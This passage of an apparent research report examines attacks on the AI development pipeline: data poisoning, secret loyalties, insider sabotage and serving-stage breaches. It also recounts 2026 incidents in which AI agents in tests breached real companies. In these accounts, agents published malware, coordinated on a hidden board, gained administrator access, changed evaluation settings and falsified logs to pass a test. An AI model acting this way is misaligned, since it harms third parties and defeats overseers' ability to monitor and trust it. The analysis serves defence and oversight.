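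Reading the training data worked better. A sample of 100 conversations from even the most diluted mixture would contain about three poisoned ones, and the monitor gave one of them its top rating, which could be enough to start an investigation. If only 0.1% of the data were poisoned, a sample of 100 would contain no poisoned conversations about nine times out of ten, so the lab would have to screen much more data.

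This seems to conflict with Boisvert and colleagues' finding that guardrails missed nearly all the poisoned traces. The results probably differ because screening works best against examples that would alarm a human reader. Lamerton and Roger's examples openly encouraged political violence, while a poisoned trace shows an agent making an ordinary-looking call to an outside server, and a subliminal dataset may contain only numbers.

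### How close this comes to a real attack

The largest models in these studies had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models have. Results at one size don't reliably predict results at another. Li and colleagues tested several published attacks under the same conditions and found that success depended heavily on the model and didn't rise or fall steadily with size. One attack, in which a backdoor planted in one language also works in others, reportedly worked almost perfectly on larger models but failed completely on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

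The researchers also gave themselves the access that a real attacker would find hardest to get. They usually put the poisoned examples straight into the final dataset and tested the model soon afterwards. At a lab, the examples would have to pass the vendor's and the lab's checks, and more training would normally follow.

There is no publicly known case of someone tampering with post-training data to change a released model. The nearest thing to a secret loyalty in use is a leading model, mentioned in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, that looked up one particular person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, its developer, xAI, called this unintended and said it came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. The case shows that a released model can defer to one person without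 anyone announcing it, but it doesn't show that anyone planted the behaviour.

Real tampering might also be hard to recognise. Li and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning examples can weaken a model's safety training, so a lab whose model became less safe after a new delivery of data couldn't conclude from that alone that the vendor had tampered with the data.

### Whether defenders have the advantage

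Banerjee (2026) argues in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than accidental misalignment. Some of his five reasons apply better to insiders than to data suppliers.

The first is that defenders can copy the attack. If they work out how someone would plant a loyalty, they can plant one themselves and learn what traces it leaves. Accidental misalignment offers no such method to copy. Banerjee calls this a weak claim because he claims only that a detection method might exist.

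He also expects attackers to have an AI inside the lab do the technical work, since planting a loyalty would be difficult for one person. The attacker would have to instruct the AI in plain language, and the lab could monitor those messages even if the AI's work was too complicated to follow. But a hostile vendor could prepare poisoned examples on its own computers, where the lab couldn't see any messages.

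He also argues that different labs' models are unlikely to have the same secret loyalty, so they can check each other's work. He acknowledges that this fails if one attacker gets into every lab or if one company pulls far ahead, which he thinks is more likely than not. Tampering at a shared vendor like Mercor might also reach several of the models that were supposed to check each other. Subliminal data would be less of a danger in this case because the labs' base models differ.

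Catching an attacker also has a lasting benefit, because a lab can fire a researcher who planted a loyalty and then retrain the model. A misaligned model, by contrast, may become misaligned again when retrained, for the same reasons. Banerjee accepts that catching attackers works less well against states, which are hard to prosecute and to keep out of a network.

Finally, only a limited number of people are likely beneficiaries of a planted loyalty. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority principals, such as senior officials and heads of AI companies, or 500 to 2,000 if insiders at the labs are included. An auditor could test for each of them by name, but Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that the auditor must also guess what triggers the loyalty. Testing 25 principals under 40 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 20,000 conversations. A large lab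 could run that many, though 2,000 principals would take 1.6 million. Twenty conversations per combination may also be too few, since 20 Petri audits with the right politician and the right condition drew out the loyalty in only one of the three diluted models.

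## Who checks changes made inside the lab and by its testing contractors?

Hostile vendors and hackers have to get their material past someone at the lab. The lab's staff and their AI agents don't face that check because they already work inside it.

### What an insider can change

A data mixture is in practice a list of sources, each with a number that sets how often the model trains on it. Suppose a lab has a mixture the size of Olmo 3's, about 6 trillion tokens, and an engineer changes one number so that a source of 1 billion tokens appears seven times instead of once. The source grows from about 0.02% of the mixture to 0.12%, and a colleague who reviews the change sees one new digit. If the source held 250 poisoned documents, the model would now train on them 1,750 times in total. Repeating documents may work less well than adding new ones, but the engineer doesn't have to write new ones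 or get them past a filter.

The training script loads the data, runs the training and saves the weights. Someone who edits it could skip a filter or change which answers earn a reward. Editing a test doesn't change the model, but loosening its grader can hide changes someone else made to the model earlier.

Software companies commonly require a second programmer to approve a change before it takes effect, and the leading labs probably do this for their main training code. The labs publish little about whether the rule covers data mixtures and short experiments, or who can override it. Most of the public material is plans and advice, such as Anthropic's plan to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs. Banerjee and Aarne recommend strict access controls, logs that nobody can alter and programmes to catch hostile insiders. They consider this kind of security significantly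 underdeveloped.

### The ByteDance intern

The best-known case of an insider sabotaging AI training happened at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, in June and July 2024. According to the company's notices, an intern on a commercial technology team wrote and altered code to disrupt model training in the team's research project. ByteDance blamed the intern's unhappiness with how the team divided its resources.

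In October 2024, posts on Chinese social media claimed the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 chips and cost millions of dollars. ByteDance called this a serious exaggeration and said its commercial products and large language models were unaffected. The company said the intern denied responsibility and blamed others. It dismissed the intern in August 2024, informed the intern's university, and sued the intern in November for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million).

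Most of this account comes from ByteDance, which was a party to the lawsuit and had a reason to play down the damage. But even by its account, one of the most junior people on a team interfered with training for weeks. Colleagues notice when their training runs fail, but someone planting a backdoor would want the runs to succeed and might go unnoticed for much longer.

### One testing firm and three labs

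Irregular is a cybersecurity company that tests AI models for several labs. In its "capture the flag" exercises, a model has to break into a made-up network and retrieve hidden text. Labs usually run such tests without the protections that released models have, to find out the most a model can do.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what went wrong in three of these exercises. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were online. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the connection.

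In the most serious incident, the made-up target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into that company's systems in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on.

In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the Python index PyPI. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to scan them for malware, and Claude used credentials from that scanner to get further into the company's systems. Claude had reasoned early on that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real, but it then persuaded itself that everything was simulated.

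In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after identifying the company as unrelated to the exercise. Anthropic notes that the newest of the three models behaved best, but warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

Only one of OpenAI's several incidents that summer belongs to this group. OpenAI (2026) says Irregular told it on 29 July about a test in which a model attacked a real website with the same name as the made-up target. Irregular's test environment was again connected to the internet by mistake. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that Meta confirmed in early August that Irregular was also involved in an incident with one of Meta's models. A separate case involved the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI),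 a government body that tests models.

| Tests | Who provided the test environment | Internet access | How the problem came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta models at Irregular | Irregular | Open by mistake | Anthropic searched its old test records |
| Anthropic and OpenAI models at UK AISI | UK AISI | Open on purpose | UK AISI's monitoring noticed unusual data transfers |
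| OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI | Blocked, but the agents got around the block | Hugging Face announced a break-in, and OpenAI later traced it to its own agents |

The fault at Irregular was discovered almost by accident. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which prompted Anthropic to review its own tests two days later. On 27 July Anthropic told Irregular what it had found, and on 29 July Irregular told OpenAI. The earliest of the three Anthropic incidents dated from April, so neither Irregular nor Anthropic had noticed it for about three months. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed either.

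Reading a sample of test records would probably not have revealed the problem. Anthropic's three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read a random 1% of the records would have had about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six. Even Anthropic's search of all those records was incomplete, because it missed a set of records in which Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January. Trying to load an outside web page from each test machine before the exercise began would have taken much less work.

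By comparison, UK AISI noticed its problem three days after the test began and contained it within about an hour. It had deliberately connected its models to the internet and was monitoring the traffic, whereas Irregular's clients thought there was no traffic to monitor.

Release testing ranked first for scrutiny because many policies and laws require it. Those rules ensure that somebody tests the model, but in this case nobody had adequately checked the test itself. A mistake at one contractor, Irregular, affected three labs and possibly more. Irregular declined to tell Martin whether other clients had been affected.

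### OpenAI's agents and the missed warnings

The Hugging Face attack began inside OpenAI, with no outside contractor involved. In May 2026, agents that OpenAI was training found that they could leave notes for one another in an internal store of software packages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Some also reached the internet through the store, and they used the notes to share what they learned.

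OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its longer technical report show that staff had several chances to step in.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled the July security incident |
| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the research network | On-call staff traced it to a hacking test and let the test continue |
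| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken control of the package store, which had crashed | They took the store offline and cancelled the agents' credentials, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face's announcement that it had been attacked | The next day, OpenAI asked as a customer whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials | They began stopping the tests, and connected them to the attack the next day |

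Three of these warnings came before the attack on Hugging Face, and someone at OpenAI looked into each one. The company had too few people who both understood what the warnings meant together and had clear instructions to stop the work.

After the tests resumed, agents built a new message board and reached the internet again. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also proposed a change to Hugging Face's private source code, but it never reached the released software. Agents in one lab's test of a model thus came close to tampering with a supplier that many developers rely on for models and data.

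Two safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the attack at OpenAI's invitation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. OpenAI had first said the models were trying to get the answers to the hacking test, ExploitGym. METR found that the agents could already produce the answers within hours of finding one another. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to check whether they had found the answers honestly.

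The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the answer, so a model could have passed without doing the task, and the attack did not raise the agents' scores. Some tasks were also impossible because the test's makers had included weaknesses that nobody could exploit. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Better checks on the test might have removed much of the reason to cheat.

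OpenAI also found a problem with the rewards used to train the model that led the attack. One agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software found a way to copy the original instead, and received a high reward. In one of the training runs behind the model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them, and training reinforced this. OpenAI thinks this may have contributed to the model's later behaviour, even though no attacker had tampered with the training.

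### What the agents did to OpenAI's own systems

The agents also made changes inside OpenAI, which matter more here than the theft from Hugging Face. From 9 July, they replaced a trusted copy of some testing software with their own version in the store where other tests would fetch it. Any test that used the replacement would have run the agents' commands, but OpenAI found no evidence that any test did.

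On 19 July, agents took control of a machine hosting their test environment, then gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research cloud. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. In *AI #195* (November 2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that five agents built on other agents' work that day to run commands on its research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code.

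The settings change is a documented case of AI agents tampering with a lab's checks on AI. A developer can't rely on a test result if the model taking the test may have changed the settings. OpenAI says it rebuilt the affected systems, and it has reported no change to training data or model weights.

Outsiders have not confirmed this part of the story. METR and Redwood's review covered events only up to 13 July, so it left out those of 19 July. The three reviewers spent six days at OpenAI and read about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, mostly with the help of AI. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although METR says it removed nothing important beyond the removals marked in the report. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI has not published the exact instructions it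 gave the agents. Without those instructions, readers can't tell how clearly OpenAI told the agents what was off limits.

### Could an AI alter its successor?

An AI agent that writes a lab's training code or data could try to pass bad goals on to the next model by adding examples that teach them, weakening a filter or changing a grader. Nobody has reported an AI doing this at a lab, but the July incidents included several of the steps this would require.

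| Step | What happened in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Gain control of the lab's research systems | Agents gained administrator access to part of them |
| Change something that other models will use | Agents replaced testing software, but no other test is known to have used it |
| Hide the change | Agents falsified small parts of about 7% of the records that METR evaluated |
| Leave something that a different model can build on | A second unreleased model found key material that earlier agents had left behind, and used it to regain administrator access |
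| Change training data, training code or weights | Not reported |
| Try to shape a later model's goals | Not reported; the agents were trying to pass a test |

Changing training data might have been no harder than some of what the agents did, but it is not public whether they could have gained access to any. To pass on its goals, an agent would also have to design data that has the intended effect, and nothing in July tested that ability.

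Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview based its reassurance mainly on the model's apparent lack of a motive. The July incidents make this less reassuring. OpenAI's agents took over research systems just to get a better score on a test, which required no long-term plan. If a lab told an agent to train a model that scores well, the agent might put the test questions into the training data or loosen the grader for the same reason. This is a projection, but it assumes only the kind of cheating that has already happened.

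To detect bad behaviour, OpenAI relies heavily on a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning. Before July, the company used such monitors on many of its most advanced training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. It now requires them for all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, staff must pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

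OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It may do less well in the next incident, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from this one. The agents also made detection easier by writing openly about their plans. One wrote that the group was attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential and that this was arguably unauthorised. An agent altering a successor's training data might leave less obvious evidence, especially if its job was to write training data.

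The protections on OpenAI's released products also help. In a test that OpenAI built after the incident, models attacked the surrounding systems over 100 times less often when running with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. But labs remove protections in some tests to see what a model can do, so they can't rely on those protections there.

METR wants labs to record all such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder. For now, the lab decides whether outsiders may look and which dates they may examine.

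## Do known incidents cluster at the least-watched stages?

A simple count of known incidents gives little support to the idea that they cluster at the least-watched stages. More happened while companies were testing or serving finished models than while they were building them. But the count depends on which attacks somebody noticed, and theft, tampering and poor work each need a separate answer.

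### The Fireworks AI breach

Fireworks AI runs open models for other companies and helps them train their own. It has more than 10,000 customers, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). On 6 October 2026, Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) explains that the intruder had reached keys and tokens that some customers had stored for evaluation jobs. On 24 October, an intruder got in again through a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines.

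Fireworks first said it had no evidence that anyone had reached customers' models or training data. On 9 November it said the intruder had reached datasets and unfinished model weights for a limited number of accounts. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) adds that the company found no effect on its main products for running and training models.

Three customers traced losses to Fireworks. Uber had built a cloud storage area for Fireworks. An intruder used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licences there on 7 October, a day after Fireworks had discovered the misuse. Uber's alerts did not go off. Notices in three American states list about 7,870 people, but Uber hasn't given a total.

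The notes company Notion lost chat transcripts from less than 1% of its customers' workspaces. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) says that on 2 November Fireworks reported the theft of a small dataset, which turned out to be made-up test data. Four days later, Fireworks warned that customer data might also be involved. Early statements about a breach are therefore weak evidence of its extent.

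Cursor, which makes a coding tool, suffered the most complicated attack. CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026) describes how a key held by Fireworks opened a store of old coding-agent traces. Some traces still contained customers' credentials, which the attackers used to get into more of Cursor's systems. On 29 October they replaced Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace with a malicious copy that tried to give them lasting remote access to each user's computer.

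The copy was available for about 11 hours, and Cursor's *Security notice* puts the number of affected users at 5,000 or fewer. Rojas (2026) reports in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* that errors in the malicious code and a lack of administrator rights stopped the remote login from working on most machines.

A theft therefore led to a change in software, but not in a model. The key to the stored traces was read-only, so the attackers couldn't have used it to change training data.

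The breach is hard to place at one stage because Cursor used Fireworks to train models as well as to serve them, and the thieves reached material from both. David also cautions that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three customers' losses.

### Fake credentials in two million prompts

To look for unreported breaches, the security company Dragos sent AI services about two million prompts containing planted secrets (Moore, 2026, *Three breaches, endless leaks*). Each secret was a unique web link or a fake login key, so if anyone used one, Dragos could tell which prompt that person had read.

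Researchers found intruders at three companies that serve models, and none of the companies had known. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) dates the earliest breach to mid-July. In the largest breach, thieves copied every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. They also copied requests that the company had rejected before a model ran, so they were probably intercepting traffic as it arrived. Real customers' prompts went through the same systems, and Dragos thinks the thieves almost certainly copied those too.

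Other people read prompts without breaking in. Some sellers on a marketplace for cheap model access recorded the prompts that passed through them, and one seller took passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand. Another secretly added about 1,000 tokens to every prompt, which could change the answers customers get without any change to the model.

OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many companies that run AI models, removed three of those companies after the research. It also withdrew 125 listings from its "zero data retention" option, under which nobody is supposed to store prompts. It had not named the three companies by 1 December, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026).

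Serving ranked second for scrutiny earlier in this report, mostly because of company policies and laws aimed at large developers. Those rules do little to make small hosting companies check their own networks. The Dragos findings are evidence against the idea that attacks concentrate upstream, but they also show that parts of a seemingly well-watched stage can get little checking.

### Why thieves want access to models

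Fireworks blames its breach on a group that practises "LLMjacking", stealing access to AI models and reselling it at the victim's expense. Greig reports that Google's security teams dealt with several such cases in 2026. Some organisations incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and some incurred $1 million before anyone cut off the thieves. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) covers breaches at three more software companies during the same wave of token theft.

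Criminals have a good reason to attack the serving stage even if the training data is easier to reach, because stolen access is worth money immediately, unlike a backdoor in training data.

Attackers also manipulate models in use through prompt injection. In three of the text-planting cases described earlier, planted pages reached a chatbot through web search. People try jailbreaks on released products so often that no list of incidents could include every attempt. If each attempt counted as an attack, downstream attacks would far outnumber upstream ones, but most attempts do little harm.

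### The incidents side by side

The table includes an incident if it meets three conditions:

- It happened in 2022 or later.
- A person or AI agent took, altered or disrupted something without permission, planted text to change a model's answers, or cheated on paid work for an AI developer.
- A public account is detailed enough to show which stage it affected.

This section excludes experiments and ordinary jailbreaks. It also excludes Scale AI's open manuals and the Poison Fountain project, because neither is known to have led to any theft or tampering, and the Grok 4 incident, because nobody seems to have planned it.

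The scrutiny column uses the earlier ranking, from 1 (most) to 5 (least). That ranking is based on disclosure, commitments and law rather than incidents, which matters because almost any place looks badly guarded after a break-in. Outside software and downloaded models have no rank.

| Incident | Stage | Scrutiny | Aim | Did a model change? | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, 2022 | Outside software | No rank | Theft | None on record | The maintainers announced it |
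| Scale AI spam, 2023–24 | Human-made data | 5 | Pay for poor work | Unknown | Leaked documents and former contractors |
| Malicious model files, 2024–25 | Downloaded models | No rank | Running hidden code | None on record at a leading developer | Security researchers found them |
| ByteDance intern, 2024 | Training | 4 | Disruption | Research training suffered; ByteDance says its commercial models did not | ByteDance dealt with it before it became public |
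| DeepSeek R1, 2025 | Gathering text | 3 | Alteration | Probably | The person who planted the text publicised it |
| Trivy, 2026 | Outside software | No rank | Theft | None on record | The Trivy team detected it |
| LiteLLM, 2026 | Outside software | No rank | Theft | None on record | Users reported it |
| Mercor, 2026 | Human-made data | 5 | Theft | None on record | Mercor credits its own staff |
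| Miasma at Microsoft, 2026 | Outside software | No rank | Theft | None on record | GitHub's automatic defences reacted |
| Irregular's tests, 2026 | Release testing | 1 | Passing a test | No | Anthropic searched old records |
| UK AISI's test, 2026 | Release testing | 1 | Passing a test | No | UK AISI's monitoring |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, 2026 | Release testing | 1 | Passing a test, through theft and alteration | None reported | Hugging Face announced a break-in |
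| Pravda network | Serving and use | 2 | Alteration | No good evidence | Researchers questioned chatbots |
| Qwen 2.5-Max, 2025 | Serving and use | 2 | Alteration | No | The person who planted the text publicised it |
| DuckDuckGo, 2026 | Serving and use | 2 | Alteration | No | The false answers were visible |
| Fireworks AI, 2026 | Serving, partly training | 2 | Theft | None reported | Fireworks noticed the misuse |
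| Cursor, 2026 | Serving and use | 2 | Theft, then alteration of software | No | Cursor found the extension the same day |
| Three serving companies, 2026 | Serving and use | 2 | Theft | None on record | Dragos's planted secrets |
| Marketplace sellers, 2026 | Serving and use | 2 | Theft | None on record | Dragos's planted secrets |

If the three serving companies are counted separately, there are 21 incidents, nine upstream and 12 downstream. All 12 downstream incidents fall under the two most-checked stages. Of the nine upstream incidents, three fall under the two least-checked rows of the ranking, five under outside software and downloaded models, and one under web text.

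Some of these incidents are connected. Trivy, LiteLLM and Mercor belong to one chain of attacks, and Fireworks and Cursor probably belong to another. One attacker also seems to have broken into two of the three serving companies. Counting each group once leaves seven incidents upstream and ten downstream. Moving Fireworks upstream would narrow the gap further.

The table isn't a random sample either. Fourteen of the 21 incidents date from 2026, and most of them involve companies that the technology press follows closely. A difference of three could easily disappear if a few more victims came forward.

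### What larger collections show

Several projects collect AI incidents on a larger scale. None of them was designed to compare how often attackers target each stage of development.

| Collection | What it collects | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Attack methods and case studies, including exercises by security teams | Attacks that victims keep private, and how often attackers use each method |
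| AI Incident Database | Harm or near-harm involving AI systems, mostly from press reports | Tampering that has caused no visible harm |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Events that its software finds in news coverage | Anything journalists didn't cover |

The OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database therefore mostly record what AI does once people are using it, so a backdoor that nobody had triggered would not appear in either.

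*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a comparison by stage. It collects 93 threats, 26 from MITRE ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers. The researchers used an OpenAI model to extract attack methods, weaknesses and affected stages from over 300 articles.

According to their summary of the results, the main attack methods fall disproportionately on pretraining and inference (running the finished model). Their introduction lists testing, inference, training and data collection as the most-targeted stages. Both lists include early and late stages, so neither supports the claim that attacks concentrate at the early stages.

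The 93 threats are also kinds of attack, not individual attacks, so a method that one research team tried once counts as much as a method that criminals use every week. The sorting has at least one obvious mistake. It lists GPT-2, a language model, among convolutional neural networks, which have a different design and are used mainly for images.

### How uneven detection distorts the count

People discover a larger share of incidents at closely watched stages, which creates detection bias. Suppose 10 attacks happen upstream and victims discover 10% of them, while 20 happen downstream and victims discover 80%. The public record would then show 1 upstream attack and 16 downstream attacks, although the true ratio is 1 to 2.

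If we knew the detection rates, we could correct the count by dividing the known attacks at each stage by that stage's rate. At 10%, one known upstream attack implies ten in total, and at 80%, the 16 known attacks at the other stage imply 20. But nobody knows the real rates, and a small error in a low rate changes the estimate a great deal. Guessing that victims discover 5% of upstream attacks instead of 10% would raise the upstream estimate to 20 and make the two stages look equally dangerous.

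Chance makes this worse. With ten upstream attacks and a 10% discovery rate, there is a 35% chance that nobody discovers any of them. The corrected estimate would then be zero, whatever discovery rate the investigator assumed.

Of the 21 incidents in the table, nine are upstream and 12 are downstream. If victims and outsiders discover upstream incidents less than three-quarters as often as downstream ones, the nine represent more real attacks than the 12. That isn't a large difference in detection, so the table doesn't show which side has more attacks.

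Downstream detection sometimes fails too, though. None of the three serving companies that Dragos identified had discovered its own breach, and all three would be missing from the table without the planted secrets. Irregular's clients also failed to notice for months that their test models were online.

Two of the attempts to change a model's answers are public partly because Pliny the Liberator wanted people to know about them. An attacker who wanted to keep a backdoor for later would hide the tampering. Known cases therefore come disproportionately from people who like publicity or don't mind being noticed.

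Research papers bias the evidence in the opposite direction. A new way to poison training data is easier to publish than another case of password theft, so collections that draw on papers can make upstream attacks look more common than they are. Papers supplied 59% of the threats that Foundjem and colleagues collected. Smith and Ingram note that academic attacks on AI often ignore practical conditions and may fail outside the laboratory, while ordinary break-ins are often easier to carry out.

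News reports and research papers therefore err in different directions. The size of each error is unknown, so averaging the two sources wouldn't give the right answer.

### Theft

Theft was the main aim in 11 of the 21 incidents, five upstream and six downstream. The victims were more alike in their access to other organisations' secrets than in their stage of development. Trivy ran inside other projects' build systems, Fireworks stored customers' keys, and the three serving companies saw every prompt their customers sent. Breaking into one such company can give an attacker access to many others.

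This fits the economics better than it fits the idea that thieves look for the least-watched stage. If they did, more known thefts should involve data mixtures or training runs, which outsiders see least. The Fireworks breach, which involved datasets and unfinished weights, is the closest example, but the group behind it apparently wanted access it could resell.

Poor checking within a company seems to help thieves once they get in. The Trivy team missed some stolen credentials, Uber's alerts did not go off, and an intruder may have spent months inside one serving company. But other companies may have been just as careless without being attacked, so these cases don't show that thieves choose their victims for weak checks.

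The evidence therefore counts against theft being concentrated upstream. This evidence is also better than the evidence on tampering, because thieves usually expose themselves by trying to use or sell what they take. Dragos found its three breaches only because somebody tried to use the fake keys.

### Alteration

Four incidents were attempts to change what a model tells people. Three worked through web search, if they worked at all, and the fourth, the DeepSeek R1 case, probably involved training. No known attack went through purchased post-training data, although the experiments show that one could.

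Attackers altered software more often than they altered models, mostly to steal credentials or gain access to computers. OpenAI's agents also changed evaluation settings. These cases show that people and AI agents can gain enough access to make changes. That is a weaker claim than saying they are changing models.

The more likely people are to discover a hidden alteration, the more reassuring the short list is. In the figures below, each attack is assumed to have the same, independent chance of discovery.

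| Hidden alterations that really happened | Chance that none is discovered, if people find 50% | If they find 10% | If they find 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 59% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% | 90% |
| 30 | Almost zero | 4% | 74% |

If people discover half of all hidden alterations, the absence of recorded cases is strong evidence that there have been very few. But if they discover only one in a hundred, there could have been 30 alterations and probably none would have been discovered. The experiments with poisoned agents and secret loyalties suggest that well-made backdoors are rarely discovered.

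The known cases therefore neither support nor refute the claim that tampering concentrates at the least-watched stages. As with poisoned web text, the lack of cases is good evidence only against widespread, obvious tampering.

### Bad incentives

The case for a link between incidents and weak checking is strongest for paid data work. Former contractors say spammers at Scale AI got paid because too few people checked their work. Other workers bought accounts to get past identity checks. Both groups exploited a specific gap in the checking, and buying human-made data was in the bottom row of the ranking.

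Investigators can also gather the evidence without anyone confessing to an attack. Reporters can interview workers, pose as buyers of accounts and read internal documents. Researchers can rerun graders and count the faults, as Rajan did. Detection is still uneven, but poor work is common enough that investigators find it when they look.

But bad incentives also exist downstream. The marketplace sellers who recorded prompts offered the lowest prices and used what customers sent them. Dragos also found that the systems of one unnamed Chinese AI lab opened links from over half of the planted prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of the requests marked as not to be collected or stored. Customers can rarely see what a serving company does with their prompts, just as labs can rarely see how an annotator reached an answer.

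Weak checking also tends to come with other conditions that encourage cheating. Annotators are often paid by the task, with short deadlines and little job security, and any of these might lead to poor work even under close supervision. To separate the causes, a vendor would have to give similar workers the same job at the same pay, check some more closely than others, and compare how often each group cheated.

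## What can be checked upstream, and at what cost?

The record of incidents is too patchy to show a lab where to put its checks, but the lab can still work out what each check would catch and cost, starting with checks on the data.

### Records and fixed copies of data

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single character changes the code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code. A lab can record each dataset's hash on arrival and recalculate it just before training. If the two hashes differ, the data has changed.

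Banerjee and Aarne recommend combining hashes with storage that nobody can overwrite, copies in several places, a second person's approval for every change, and a log of each filter and edit. They also recommend recording the address and collection time of each web page, and which model wrote each machine-written example.

These measures catch changes made after the data arrives, such as an intruder editing a vendor's delivery on the lab's servers. They don't catch a page that someone poisoned before the crawler copied it, because the lab's first copy would already be poisoned. They also fail if the person who changes the data can change the recorded hash, so the lab has to keep the two under separate control.

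Publishers of the datasets that were only lists of web addresses could have stored a hash of each page beside its address. Developers could then have rejected pages that changed after an attacker bought an expired domain. They would also have lost every page with a harmless edit, such as a corrected spelling mistake.

Calculating hashes takes little compute. The larger burden is delay, because researchers change their datasets often and each change would need approval and a new record. Banerjee and Aarne think this is one reason companies don't adopt such measures, and they want research into less disruptive versions.

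Hashes also work well on a finished model, because its weights no longer change, so a lab can check that the copy it is running matches the one it approved. But during training, the weights change at every step. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, so keeping a copy from each of 100,000 steps would need 200 petabytes. Banerjee and Aarne suggest making training exactly repeatable, so that an auditor could rerun part of it and compare the results, but nobody has a practical way to do this at full scale yet.

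Labs publish little about how many of these measures they use. In what it calls a rough research note, Forethought guesses that the leading companies don't track all their training data in a tamper-proof way or reliably stop someone from swapping a released model for another.

### Filtering and sampling

Every large developer filters web text, mainly to improve its quality. Banerjee and Aarne estimate how effective a filter would have to be against poisoned text. They assume that 250 poisoned documents are enough to create a backdoor and that a filter removes 99.9% of them. An attacker would then need to plant about 250,000 documents, or 287 million tokens, which is only 0.0003% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens.

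They conclude that even extremely accurate filters let too much through. But by the same figures, the filter forces an attacker to plant 250,000 related documents instead of 250, which takes a thousand times as much work and is harder to hide. The bigger weakness is that an attacker may write text specially to get past the filter, which might then catch almost none of it.

A lab can also read a random sample. Suppose 250 documents in a billion are bad and a reader checks a million. Each bad document has a 99.9% chance of being left out, so the chance of missing all 250 is 0.999^250, or 78%, and the chance of seeing at least one is 22%. The table also gives the chances for a reader who doesn't always recognise a bad document.

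| Documents read | Chance of finding one, if the reader recognises all of them | If the reader recognises 1 in 10 | If the reader recognises 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 22% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| 12 million | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 120 million | Almost 100% | 95% | 26% |
| 1 billion | 100% | Almost 100% | 92% |

A person reading one document a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would take 100 years to read 12 million. An AI model could do it much more cheaply. If documents average 1,000 tokens and the model costs $1 per million tokens, reading 12 million would cost $12,000, and reading the whole billion would cost $1 million. A leading lab could afford either, so recognising the poison is a bigger obstacle than reading enough text.

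False alarms are another problem. A model that wrongly flagged one harmless document in a thousand would produce a million false alarms from the full billion, alongside at most 250 real cases. The lab could delete everything flagged and lose only 0.1% of its data, but it would never learn that somebody had attacked it.

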